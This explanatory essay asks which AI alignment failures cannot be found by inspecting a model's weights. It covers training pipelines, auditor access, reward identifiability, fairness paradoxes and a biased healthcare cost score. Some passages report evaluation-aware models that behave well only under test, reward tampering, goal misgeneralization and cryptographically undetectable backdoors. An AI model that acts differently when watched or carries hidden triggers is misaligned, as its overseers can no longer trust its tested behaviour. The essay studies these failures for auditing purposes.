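# Which alignment failures cannot be detected by inspecting the trained model alone

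## What does inspecting a trained model involve, and where else can a failure come from?

AI alignment aims to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want of them. An alignment failure, in the broad sense that matters to auditors, occurs when a system does its task competently but still fails the people who use it or live with its decisions. The cause may lie in the trained model, which consists of the network's architecture (the layout of its computations) and its weights (the numbers, often billions of them, set by training). Interpretability methods explain a model's behaviour by examining its weights and its activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output. The cause can also lie outside the model, in the data, the people who judged the data, the training code or the product around the model.

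Detecting many failures would still require outside evidence even if interpretability tools improved, because what makes the behaviour a failure is a fact about the world or about somebody's intentions, and that fact may not be anywhere in the network.

### How a language model is made

Developers train a language model in a sequence of stages rather than writing its abilities by hand. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Developers often publish only the final weights, but the Allen Institute for AI also released the data, code and intermediate weights of its Olmo 3 models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the full sequence of training stages in *Olmo 3*.

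Training begins with pretraining. Software splits a vast body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the average of −log p(next token | text so far). This prediction error is the pretraining objective. An objective is the quantity that training pushes the model to increase or reduce. Olmo 3 was trained this way on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size, so that it could handle long documents.

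A pretrained model mostly just continues text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base continued the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, followed by text about an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and some calendar facts about 2009.

At this stage, developers choose which text the model learns from. Ettinger and colleagues drew a mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text, giving extra weight to documents they rated higher in quality. That selection affects the weights, but the weights contain no list of the documents or record of what the filters removed. Models memorise some passages, and Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that outsiders have extracted training data through ordinary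 query access. Recovering a passage shows that it was in the data, but not what the developers left out.

Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to answer. It uses the same measure of prediction error, but the data now consist of prompts paired with answers that somebody chose as good. Each answer is a label, a recorded response that training treats as correct. People decide who writes the answers, under what instructions, and how many to take from another model instead. If a writer guessed, training treats the guess the same way as a well-founded answer.

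In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Where the aim is to please people, the score usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained on preference data, which are records of which of two or more responses a judge liked better. In the standard Bradley–Terry form, the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), and the probability that a judge prefers A is

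1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each judgement is entered only as a win for answer A or answer B, so the formula doesn't include whether the judge checked the facts or chose the longer answer because it looked thorough. Lambert lists a bias towards length among the known hazards and calls the reward "at best a proxy objective". A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters.

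For mathematics and code, developers can replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer. They then apply human judgement when they design the checker. Either way, the finished model does not include the reward model or checker that produced the scores.

Developers also make decisions that aren't part of any single training stage. For the larger Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues ran the 100-billion-token stage twice in parallel, merged the results and used evaluations to choose which version to continue with. In the later stages, they repeated each run with different learning rates and other settings. The final weights don't contain the rejected versions or the test scores used to reject them.

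### What an inspector can do with the weights

The simplest way to inspect a model is to run it, which produces responses and the probability the model gave to each token. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent, and that two models with identical answers may compute them in quite different ways.

A probe is a small classifier, often just a logistic regression, that an inspector trains on the model's activations to predict some property of the input or the answer, such as whether a statement is false. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but Naseem (2026) warns in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* that the model may not use it. The inspector must also supply labelled examples, and any errors in those labels carry over to the probe.

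Sparse autoencoders don't need such labels. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes them as small two-layer networks that rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, with only a few active at once. For a given input, the autoencoder produces a list of active dictionary entries, called latents, and a person or another model must then work out what each one represents. The dictionary depends on the text used to build it. For example, a dictionary built from chat transcripts has a good entry for refusing harmful requests, which one built from general web text tends to lack.

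Steering tests whether a direction affects the model's behaviour. The inspector adds the direction to the activations while the model runs and observes whether the behaviour changes. This provides evidence of causation, whereas a probe shows only correlation.

Finally, an inspector can compare two versions of a model, which is called model diffing. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens before and after fine-tuning, which shows which tokens became more or less likely. These shifts can appear even in text unrelated to the behaviour that fine-tuning targeted. However, the comparison requires an earlier set of weights, so it uses more than the trained model alone.

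### Kinds of access

The access a developer grants limits how much of this an outside auditor can do. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations, the gradients (which show how small changes would alter the result) and the freedom to fine-tune the model. Grey-box access is anything between the two. Outside-the-box access covers training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and the findings of internal tests. According to the paper's inventory of audit techniques, white-box access alone does not let an auditor evaluate the data or the methodology.

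Definitions of white-box access vary. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes the training procedure and source code, though typically not the training data. Casper and colleagues' definition is more useful for judging what weights can reveal because it excludes the code.

More access to a model's internals does not always help an auditor much. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how many of a model's layers each auditor could read, how many queries it could make and how large it was. Access to internals was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the model's response to a different input as the real one. For detecting lies by four large language models, access to a single hidden layer gave the crucial improvement. For estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, more queries and a larger auditor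 helped more than access to internals. The researchers did not vary access to documents or logs, which they name as a possible extension, so the experiment does not show how much outside evidence would help.

That outside evidence is harder for auditors to get. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) places a detailed breakdown of training datasets, including how developers curated them, at its third level of access. It describes the second level as clearly within reach for leading companies today.

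### Sources of failure outside the model

The training objective can be wrong. It may reward something that diverges from what people want, or a bug may make the implemented objective differ from the planned one. In both cases, a model can score very well on the objective while serving its users badly.

The data-collection process covers everything that determines which cases are recorded, what is recorded about them and who judges them. If the resulting data misrepresent the world, a model that fits them closely will reproduce the misrepresentation. Casper and colleagues mention judges drawn from an unrepresentative group. An auditor who learns of this knows which social biases to test for. Data collection and the training objective overlap as sources of failure, since a hurried judge's choices are data when the developer collects them and become the objective once a reward model is trained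 on them.

The deployment context covers the prompts, tools, users, permissions and institutions around a model in use. It includes the scaffold, which is the software that supplies the model's prompts, memory and tools. The same weights can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. If a model that summarises medical notes sometimes drops a detail, a doctor who also reads the notes will catch the omission, but an insurer who reads only the summary will not. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the term "abstraction errors" for judging a whole system from one component examined in isolation. They argue that risk arises from the interaction of digital systems, hardware and governance, and that a model can do harm even if its developer never releases it.

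### What the model does, why, and whether it is wrong

We can ask three separate questions about any failure: what the model does, why it came to do it, and whether that behavior is wrong. Inspecting the model helps most with the first.

The group-treatment experiment by Goyal and colleagues shows the difference well, although they designed it for another purpose. They trained 1,650 small classifiers and had their auditors estimate each one's demographic parity gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups:

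Δ = | E[f(x) | group 1] − E[f(x) | group 0] |.

An auditor can estimate Δ by querying the finished classifier, but it is harder to determine why a particular classifier has a gap of, say, 0.2. Each classifier learned from its own synthetic data, and the researchers also added a term to the objective that penalised the gap in some classifiers and rewarded it in others. A gap of 0.2 might come from the data or from the added term, and the setting an auditor could use to determine which is in the training script.

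Whether a gap of 0.2 is wrong depends on what the model is used for, which can't be determined from the classifier's arithmetic. A model that predicts breast cancer risk should show a large gap between women and men, but the same gap in a model that shortlists job applicants may be illegal.

Inspection can be of some help with the other two questions. Model diffing can tie a behaviour to one stage of training. Training-data attribution estimates which examples pushed a model towards an output, but it needs the training data. Barez and colleagues generally treat it separately from the analysis of mechanisms because it traces behaviour to the data without examining the model's internal computation.

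Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which a single latent tracked the correct answers in a standard test of grammatical acceptability more accurately than the test's official labels did. A model's internals can therefore sometimes hold better information than a dataset. But someone needed a standard of acceptability independent of both to know that the latent was right and the labels were wrong.

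### Outer and inner misalignment

Alignment researchers distinguish outer from inner misalignment, a distinction easily confused with the one between failures that inspection misses and failures that it finds. Outer misalignment means that the objective is wrong, so a model could satisfy it fully and still do harm. Inner misalignment means that the model learned a different goal from the one the objective expressed. An early source, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), raised the problem of inner misalignment for "mesa-optimizers", trained models that themselves search for ways to meet some goal.

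Later work often uses the term goal misgeneralization, which Shah, Varma and colleagues define in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) as a system competently pursuing an undesired goal that leads to good performance in training but bad performance in new situations. They stress that this can happen even when the specification is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game in which an agent is rewarded if and only if it collects a coin. The agent learns to go to the end of the level, which during training was nearly equivalent to collecting the coin.

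Inspecting a model can fail to identify inner failures and can reveal outer ones, although the names suggest the opposite. Suppose an inspector establishes with certainty that the game-playing agent heads for the end of the level and ignores coins. That is a failure if the designers wanted it to collect coins, but the same weights are fine if they wanted a fast runner and put the coin there as decoration (a formal version of this argument exists). Some outer failures are obvious from the model alone. When a reward favours length, anyone who runs the model can see that its answers are too long. A model that has faithfully learned mistaken labels is harder to detect, because its internals may look like those of any competent predictor.

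Even classifying a failure as outer or inner requires evidence from outside the model. *Outer vs inner misalignment* proposes using the original reward function to score competent but undesirable behaviour in a new setting. A high score indicates an outer failure and a low score an inner one. The inspector therefore needs the reward function, and according to the essay, there may be several reasonable ways to apply it in settings very unlike training. Both failures can also occur together. Reward tampering, where a system interferes with the mechanism that scores it, fits these classes so poorly that the essay puts it in a separate category, though *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says it can count as goal misgeneralization.

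The essay's refined version classifies a failure by how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. The failure is outer if correcting a few examples would have been enough, and inner if the model would have drifted the same way under almost any rewards. To apply this test, an investigator needs the rewards the model received in training and a way to estimate what effect different rewards would have had.

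## Why can the weights alone not settle whether a model is aligned?

A property is identifiable when the available evidence is enough, in principle, to determine it. If two situations would leave exactly the same evidence, no tool can tell them apart from that evidence. This problem arises more than once in alignment, because systems with the same weights can behave differently, and systems that behave the same way can still differ in their goals or in whether that behaviour is acceptable.

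### One model in two clinics

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C),

where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffold and C is the rest of the deployment context. An auditor who knows only M cannot work out B, just as nobody can work out x + y + z from x.

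The paper's example is a single model that gives clinical advice in two deployments. Deployment A returns the model's first response to each question. In deployment B, the scaffold makes the model ask for the patient's history, current medications and known allergies before it recommends anything. When someone asks about a drug interaction, A answers without this information, while B withholds a recommendation until somebody provides it. The difference could be serious if the patient has an allergy that nobody mentioned. Because the weights are identical, examining them could not show which deployment is safer.

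Put this way, the argument is almost a truism, and it leaves open how much the scaffold (S) and context (C) change. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that the model (M) would be enough if the scaffold and context were fixed or irrelevant. They argue that neither is usually true in practice, and in their own experiment, a scaffold that transformed one model's answers had no measurable effect on another's. An auditor therefore has to ask how much each property depends on the scaffold and context.

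Safety engineers in older fields start from the conditions in which a system will operate. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that engineers assess a self-driving vehicle for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. Work on large AI models more often considers dangers that aren't tied to any one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

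Whether a model is being misused can depend entirely on context outside the model. In *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of phishing. A phishing email might mention an urgent project deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link, but an honest colleague could send the same text. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used, and say their argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and reward hacking.

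A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model itself. That is a reasonable point about where to intervene, but it doesn't help an auditor draw conclusions from the weights. For example, training a model to refuse certain requests may be worthwhile, even though an auditor can't tell from its refusals how a hospital will use it.

### One behaviour, many goals

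Even if the scaffold and context are fixed and the auditor can watch the system at work, it is still hard to infer what goal, if any, the behaviour serves.

Behavioural tests alone cannot settle whether a model is aligned. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) considers "evaluation-aware" models, whose behaviour depends on signs that a test is under way. Such a model can comply throughout a finite set of tests and behave differently elsewhere. Passing the tests therefore shows only that it is one of many possible models that comply under those conditions. Santos-Grueiro demonstrated this by using ordinary fine-tuning to make a small Llama model that complied when the prompt explicitly announced an evaluation and diverged when the prompt only implied one. Santos-Grueiro proposes using evidence beyond inputs and outputs, which is an argument for looking inside the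 model.

However, goals can remain ambiguous even when an observer knows everything an agent would do in its environment. The theory of reinforcement learning makes this precise. An agent moves between states by taking actions, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) gives a number for each step from state s to state s′ by action a. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. The best policy maximises the expected value of

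r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Developers sometimes add extra rewards to guide an agent while it learns, but these can encourage the wrong behavior. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at its destination. If a developer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction, the bicycle can get more points by going in circles than by arriving.

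Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and define a new reward:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential-based reward shaping, and it never changes which policies are best, because the additions cancel along any path. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) after discounting, and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) remains. That amount depends on where the agent starts and not on anything it does. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make the agent choose a worse policy in some environment.

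Two such rewards can look quite different. In a simple example, a robot is either in the hall or at its dock, and at each step it can stay or move. Let γ = 0.5. The first reward, R₁, is 1 for every step that ends at the dock. Setting Φ(hall) = 0 and Φ(dock) = 4 gives R₂.

| Step | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 |
| Hall to dock | 1 | 3 |
| Dock to dock | 1 | −1 |
| Dock to hall | 0 | −4 |

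Under R₁, going to the dock and staying there is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 from either state. Waiting one step in the hall first, or leaving the dock for one step and returning, is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.

Under R₂, a robot in the hall gets 3 for moving to the dock and loses 1 at every later step, for a total of 3 − 0.5 − 0.25 − … = 2. Waiting a step first is worth 1, as before. From the dock, staying is worth −1 − 0.5 − 0.25 − … = −2, while leaving and coming back is worth −4 + 0.5 × 2 = −3. The best policy is again to go to the dock and stay there.

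Even someone who watched the robot forever could not tell which reward it was trained on. But R₂ penalises every step the robot spends at the dock, so someone who saw only that penalty might conclude that the designers wanted the robot to be somewhere else.

This ambiguity is harmless because potential-based shaping preserves the best policies in every environment with the same states and discount factor. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the full ambiguity is wider. Even unlimited data from an optimal policy cannot distinguish between reward functions that make the same actions best. We can construct such a reward function by choosing any value for each state, then setting the rewards so that the best actions achieve exactly that value and all other actions achieve less.

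The wider ambiguity matters when the environment changes. For example, an action might lead to state X half the time and state Y the other half. One reward function gives 1 for either state, and another gives 3 for X and −1 for Y. Both average 1, so they lead to the same choices. In a new environment where the action always leads to Y, the first still gives 1 but the second gives −1. If the alternative gives 0 and everything else is equal, an agent maximising the first reward should take the action and an agent maximising the second should avoid it. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the effects of actions differ between the two environments, a very broad class of data leaves the reward in the new one essentially unconstrained.

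If a network's weights are frozen, they already determine its response to each new input, whatever goal we attribute to it. Ambiguity about the goal matters if the system learns or plans afresh in a new environment, or if an auditor has to predict its behaviour there from its behaviour in the current one.

Preference data can reveal more about a reward than behaviour does. In the Bradley–Terry form used to train reward models, a judge who prefers one answer 73% of the time implies a difference in score of 1, and 88% implies a difference of 2. The judge's inconsistency therefore shows how much better one answer is, whereas perfectly consistent choices would reveal only the order. Skalse and colleagues show that enough of these noisy comparisons, covering every possible stretch of behaviour, determine the reward for every step that can occur. The result requires unlimited data and judges whose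 errors follow the formula exactly, which is unlikely with real judges. It also requires the comparisons themselves, which an auditor with only the weights doesn't have.

A later and fuller paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), studies methods that infer a reward from behaviour. It concludes that eliminating the ambiguity is unrealistic, except possibly in very narrow domains.

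### A rational agent or its mirror image

So far we have assumed that the agent is good at getting what its reward function favours. Without that assumption, the ambiguity is much worse. For example, a chess player who loses every game as fast as possible may be a hopeless player who wants to win or an expert who wants to lose.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, generalize this. They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy π completely still has to find the pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

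For any planner p, define an opposite planner −p that does with each reward what p would do with its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

If p is perfectly rational, −p is perfectly anti-rational, meaning it pursues the worst result by its own reward function. A rational agent with reward R and an anti-rational agent with reward −R therefore do the same thing in every situation. The robot at its dock may be maximising R₁, or it may be trying to maximise −R₁ and failing as badly as possible. More observation cannot tell these apart, because the observer already knows the whole policy.

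Preferring the simpler explanation can't distinguish the original planner and reward from their mirror image. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. The mirror image needs only two extra minus signs, so its program is about as long as the original's.

Simplicity also favours useless explanations. Any planner-reward pair that fits π must contain enough information to generate π, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of π. Several useless pairs come close to that minimum. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that ignores its reward and always produces π. Another combines a reward of 1 for whatever π does in each state with a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward.

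A sensible account of a human being is probably longer, since it has to specify our biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support this conjecture about length with informal arguments. They prove their results about the empty and mirror-image explanations, but the proofs assume a programming language in which operations such as negation are short.

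Inspecting the agent's internals would help to some extent. An inspector who found an internal quantity that looked like a reward could change it and see whether the behaviour followed, which would rule out a planner that ignores its reward. It is harder to determine whether the quantity is a reward or a cost. A program that picks the action with the highest reward and one that picks the action with the lowest cost can be the same program with the numbers negated, and "reward" and "cost" are our descriptions of those numbers.

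People do work out what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by shared "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. For example, we assume that somebody who trips on the stairs didn't mean to fall, which we could not have learned from observing behaviour alone.

### The same numbers, fair and unfair

An auditor may only want to know whether a system's decisions are acceptable, regardless of its goals. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) constructs two cases with identical statistics but different intuitive answers to this question. Both cases can be illustrated with a lender.

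In both cases, applicants belong to one of two groups of equal size, A = 1 or A = −1, and the result is Y = 1 if the applicant repays and Y = −1 if not. About 88% of the first group repay, compared with 12% of the second.

In the first case, the profiling case, the lender has two facts about each applicant. X₁ is a fact such as the language spoken at home, and it reveals the applicant's group exactly, so X₁ = A. X₂ reflects financial activity and equals Y plus random noise. The most accurate score is X₁ + X₂. Two applicants with the same financial record then receive scores 2 points apart because they speak different languages at home.

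In the income case, the lender knows only one fact about each applicant, X₃, which is something like income. Income differs between the groups, and the chance of repaying depends on income alone. The most accurate score is X₃ itself, so applicants with the same income get the same score regardless of group.

Hardt and colleagues chose the distributions so that group, repayment and the most accurate score have the same joint distribution in both cases. Any test that uses only these three quantities must give the same result in both cases. Their own test, equalized odds, requires the score to be independent of group among people with the same repayment outcome. The most accurate score fails this test in both cases, and subtracting the group variable from the score makes it pass. In the profiling case, the subtraction removes the profiling and leaves the financial record, but in the income case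 it gives people with equal incomes different scores because of their group.

Examining the features does not settle the matter either. If all three appear in one dataset with X₃ = X₁ + X₂, a model that adds the first two columns and a model that uses only the third will give every applicant the same score. The weights would show which columns a model uses, but not what the columns mean or whether income causes repayment or merely accompanies it, because those are facts about borrowers. The example also assumes that the records of who repaid are correct, and wrong labels would add another problem.

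### Three senses of "cannot be detected"

People say that a failure cannot be detected in a model when they mean quite different things, and each calls for a different remedy.

The weights may not contain the relevant fact. Examples are the clinical scaffold and the list of documents that a developer filtered out before training. If the weights would have been the same whether or not such a fact were true, no advance in interpretability could recover it from them. The auditor would have to consult the prompts, the logs or the people who made the decisions.

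Alternatively, the weights may contain the behaviour but not the standard that makes it a failure. An inspector could perfectly describe the lender's score, or how the game-playing agent ignores the coin, and still not know whether anything was wrong. To know that, the inspector would also need a statement of what the system is for, a law, or a judgement by the people it affects.

Finally, the fact may be in the weights, but no feasible method can find it. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, so nobody can try them all. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains certain kinds of model can plant behaviours that no efficient method can find, even with full access to the weights. In other cases, better tools may make the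 search feasible.

### Would perfect inspection find everything?

One objection is that a perfect inspector would know the model's output for every possible input and so would miss nothing. A trained model is a mathematical function, so its weights determine its output once we fix its input and the random numbers used to choose among possible tokens. The scaffold and the users can affect the model only through its input.

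Much of this is right. A perfect inspector would find every hidden trigger, including those that cryptography hides from efficient methods. It would also identify the evaluation-aware models that Santos-Grueiro describes, because a model that behaves well only under test conditions differs from a reliably well-behaved one on some input, and the inspector would know which input. Given the scaffold's code, the inspector could even work out how the model would respond in each of the two clinics. It would be a mistake to present these limits on real inspectors as facts about what the weights contain.

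Even when we know a network's every output, more than one explanation of how it works can fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on logical tasks so that they could check every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many parts of the network reproduced its behaviour without error, and a single part could have several valid interpretations as a set of logic gates. The researchers also started from two algorithms and found that, by the usual causal test, the network perfectly implemented both, each in more than one place. Larger networks might be less ambiguous, and Méloux and colleagues note that people may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them predict or control a model, but that isn't enough for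 an auditor who wants to say which goal a network is "really" pursuing.

Even an inspector who could perfectly predict the model's outputs would need to be told which inputs will occur. The model's function covers every possible prompt, including vast numbers that nobody will ever type, and for a general-purpose model some of the outputs would certainly be terrible. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, should not be expected to settle whether a model can be misused, because "the answer is always yes". The inspector therefore needs to know how often the bad cases will come up in a particular deployment. That depends on the users, the scaffold and, for a model with tools, whatever the tools return, none of which is in M.

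If the inspector tried to avoid the question by demanding good behaviour on every possible input, the model would have to refuse some legitimate users. In the phishing example, a marketer and a fraudster can send the same request, so a model that never helps the fraudster must also refuse the marketer.

The inspector also needs a standard to judge the model against. A complete table of the lender's scores would not show which were unfair, and a complete table of the robot's movements would not show whether its owner wanted it at the dock. A language model's weights contain a great deal of information about what people approve of, but that information could be wrong, and checking it would require evidence from people. Watching what they do would not be enough, because the same actions can be consistent with different preferences. Either the people concerned have to say what they want, or somebody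 has to make an assumption about it that others can examine and dispute.

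## What happens when the label measures the wrong thing?

A model can predict its label almost perfectly and still pick out the wrong people if the label records something other than what the model's users care about. The best-documented case is a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The score predicted patients' medical costs, but health systems treated it as a measure of how ill patients would be.

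### Why cost understates illness

Care-management programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. The help is expensive, so health systems use tools that rank patients by predicted need. By industry estimates at the time, such tools scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

The score used one year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. It did not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For patients above the 55th, the system prompted their primary care doctor to consider enrolling them.

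Predicting cost seemed reasonable, but spending depends on whether sick people get treated as well as on how sick they are. The programme was partly meant to save money, insurance claims record spending precisely, and sicker people tend to cost more. The Society of Actuaries had also compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted costs.

Suppose each chronic condition leads to $3,000 of care a year for patients who can easily see a doctor, and $2,400 for patients who struggle to find transport or time off work. Two patients with four conditions each, one from each group, then cost $12,000 and $9,600. A model that predicts both amounts exactly will rank the second patient lower, and that patient would need a fifth condition to reach the first patient's score. If these obstacles affect Black patients more often, Black patients will on average be sicker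 than White patients with the same predicted cost, even if the model predicts every patient's cost correctly.

In Obermeyer and colleagues' data, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than White patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had less inpatient surgery and specialist care but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest poverty, discrimination and mistrust of doctors as causes, and cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor. Their data are stronger evidence of the spending gap than of its causes.

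### Comparing the score with patients' health

The researchers followed 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. They had the score's inputs, outputs and objective, which outsiders rarely get for a commercial product. They also had medical records with diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings.

Their test was calibration across race. For a score R and an outcome Y, it asks whether

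E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

meaning that Black and White patients with the same score have the same outcome on average. The answer depends on which outcome the auditor uses for Y.

| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

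The score roughly passes when the outcome is cost but clearly fails when it is illness. At the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients. Their diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia were also worse at the same score. The programme's extra care could have changed these measurements, so the researchers ran separate checks to rule out a large effect.

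The comparison worked because the health measures did not come from the label. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical decision tools before hospitals deploy them, gives three conditions for such a measure. The measure must not be a function of the training label or of the features that make up the label, a clinician must be able to defend it as tracking need, and it must come from outside the model's training pipeline. The framework's software warns auditors who use the label as the measure of need.

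Chronic conditions meet these requirements fairly well, but a patient who never sees a doctor may go undiagnosed, so the same obstacles that reduce spending can also hide illness. If so, the true racial gap in health was probably larger than the one in the table. Blood tests depend less on a doctor's judgement, though only patients who get tested have results.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have cleared the cost model. That is right for checks of predictive accuracy, but the paper extends the claim to checks of construct validity, which is harder to accept. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, defines construct validity as the degree to which an algorithm predicts what it was meant to predict. A cost score that health systems use to find sick people falls short by that definition.

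### What a different label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the size of the problem by simulating a group of selected patients with no racial gap in health. They replaced the least ill White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the Black share of the group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used each patient's actual illness during the year, which no algorithm could have known in advance, so 46.5% is not a forecast of what a better model would achieve.

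They then trained three models of their own in the same way, without race, changing only the label. The table gives the results for the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
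| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models selected patients who were both expensive and ill, and a developer could have defended any of them on accuracy. But the share of selected patients who were Black nearly doubled from the first label to the last.

When the researchers contacted the score's developer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the result. On one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then kept the inputs and training process but changed the label from cost to an index that combined cost and health. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The paper describes this as a first step toward including such improvements in a future version of the product.

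### What an inspector of the weights would have seen

An inspector with full access to the weights could have worked out which inputs raised a patient's score and by how much. With records of later spending, the inspector could also have confirmed that the model predicted cost accurately, and about equally well for Black and White patients. The model was trained to predict cost, so it met its objective.

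The same weights would suit an insurer setting aside money for next year's bills, because it needs less money for a patient who will receive less care. The score fails when a hospital uses it to decide who needs a nurse, and the weights don't show that the hospital is using it for this purpose.

The weights also can't show how much illness each dollar of spending represents. Suppose the inspector finds that when two patients have the same diagnoses, the model gives a lower score to the one with fewer specialist visits. That patient may have a milder illness, or may have been unable to get an appointment. To find out which, the inspector would need evidence about the patients.

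Removing race as an input doesn't help much, and the developer had already done so. Past spending and procedures reflect the same obstacles to care, so a model can predict lower costs for the people who face them without data on their race. A developer could also remove every input that reflects access to care, perhaps leaving only diagnoses. The model would then predict something like the average cost of each illness, and the racial gap in health would probably shrink. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines the choice of inputs for this case. But such a model would predict cost less accurately, so a developer who judged models by their error on cost would reject it in favour of the one that caused the problem.

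### Would an expert have noticed?

A doctor or health economist who could read the model might have spotted the mistake by putting two facts together. They would have seen how heavily the score depended on past spending. Obermeyer and colleagues also note that researchers had known for at least two decades that less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs.

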